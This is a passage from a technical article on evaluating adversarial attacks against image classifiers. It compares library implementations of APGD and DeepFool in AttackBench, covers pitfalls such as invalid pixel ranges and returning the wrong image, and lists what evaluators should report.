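Some of the differences between implementations were very large.

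| Attack and dataset | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, $\ell_1$, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original) | 26% (ART) | one random start or five |
| APGD, $\ell_2$, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original) | loss based on scores or cross-entropy |
| APGD, $\ell_\infty$, ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original) | loss based on scores or cross-entropy |
| DeepFool, $\ell_2$, CIFAR-10 | 40.6% (Foolbox) | 32.3% (ART) | not explained |

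APGD works with a fixed perturbation budget, so AttackBench runs it ten times, within the limit of 2000 passes per image, to search for the smallest budget that succeeds. Extra random starts would normally strengthen an attack, but ART's five starts use up the passes before the search reaches the smaller budgets. The ImageNet results also show that the original code is not always the best.

An attack can also return the wrong image. A minimum-norm attack such as FMN crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, so its last image may be correctly classified or farther from the original than an earlier success. Cinà and colleagues point out that some implementations return the last image, so AttackBench records the closest successful one itself. They cite *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), which found an implementation error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (Cleverhans, ART, Foolbox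 and Torchattacks) and called for retesting the defences evaluated with that code.

AttackBench includes the pixel range in its definition of the problem, but its benchmarking algorithm records only distances and numbers of passes and does not separately test the range. The "out-of-bounds" errors it reports are crashes in the code, not pixels outside the range. A high score is therefore not evidence that an implementation returns valid images. Code that follows DeepFool's original steps without adding a clipping step can return invalid images, so users should check the smallest and largest pixel values directly.

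A quick test of any implementation is to remove the limit on the perturbation's size. The attack should then succeed on every image, because it can replace the whole picture with one from another class and stay within the valid pixel range. One implementation of an attack called BB succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images for $\ell_1$, which suggests a fault in the attack rather than robust classifiers. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise users to audit an implementation before they rely on it. Running a second library on a few dozen images takes little time and is a good way to start.

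### What to report

An average distance is hard to interpret if the attack failed on some images. Averaging only the successes can make a weak attack appear to find smaller perturbations, as in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives. Recording failures as zero would be worse, because the images that were hardest to attack would lower the average most.

The median avoids the problem if fewer than half of the attacks fail, because the evaluator ranks each failure above every success and takes the middle distance. Mura and colleagues prefer the median partly because a few extreme distances affect it less than they affect the mean. A curve of robust accuracy against budget gives more information than the median. On this curve, images for which the attack failed count as correctly classified at every budget, and images that the classifier got wrong before the attack count as errors at every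 budget, including zero.

A reader needs the following details to interpret or repeat the measurement.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Norm | the norm and pixel scale, and whether the figure refers to the image after clipping and rounding |
| Range | the valid range, the input normalisation, and whether the attack enforces the range throughout or only at the end |
| Rounding | the method of conversion to 8-bit values, with success rates before and after |
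| Iterations | the number of steps, restarts, and forward and backward passes per image |
| Implementation | the library and version, the loss, and any settings that differ from the defaults |
| Success rate | the share of attacked images with a valid error, with no limit on size |
| Failures | how they enter the average, and how the average treats images that the classifier already got wrong |
| Lower bound | any certified distance, and whether the certificate includes the pixel range |
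| Training seeds | the number of networks per training method and the spread of their results |
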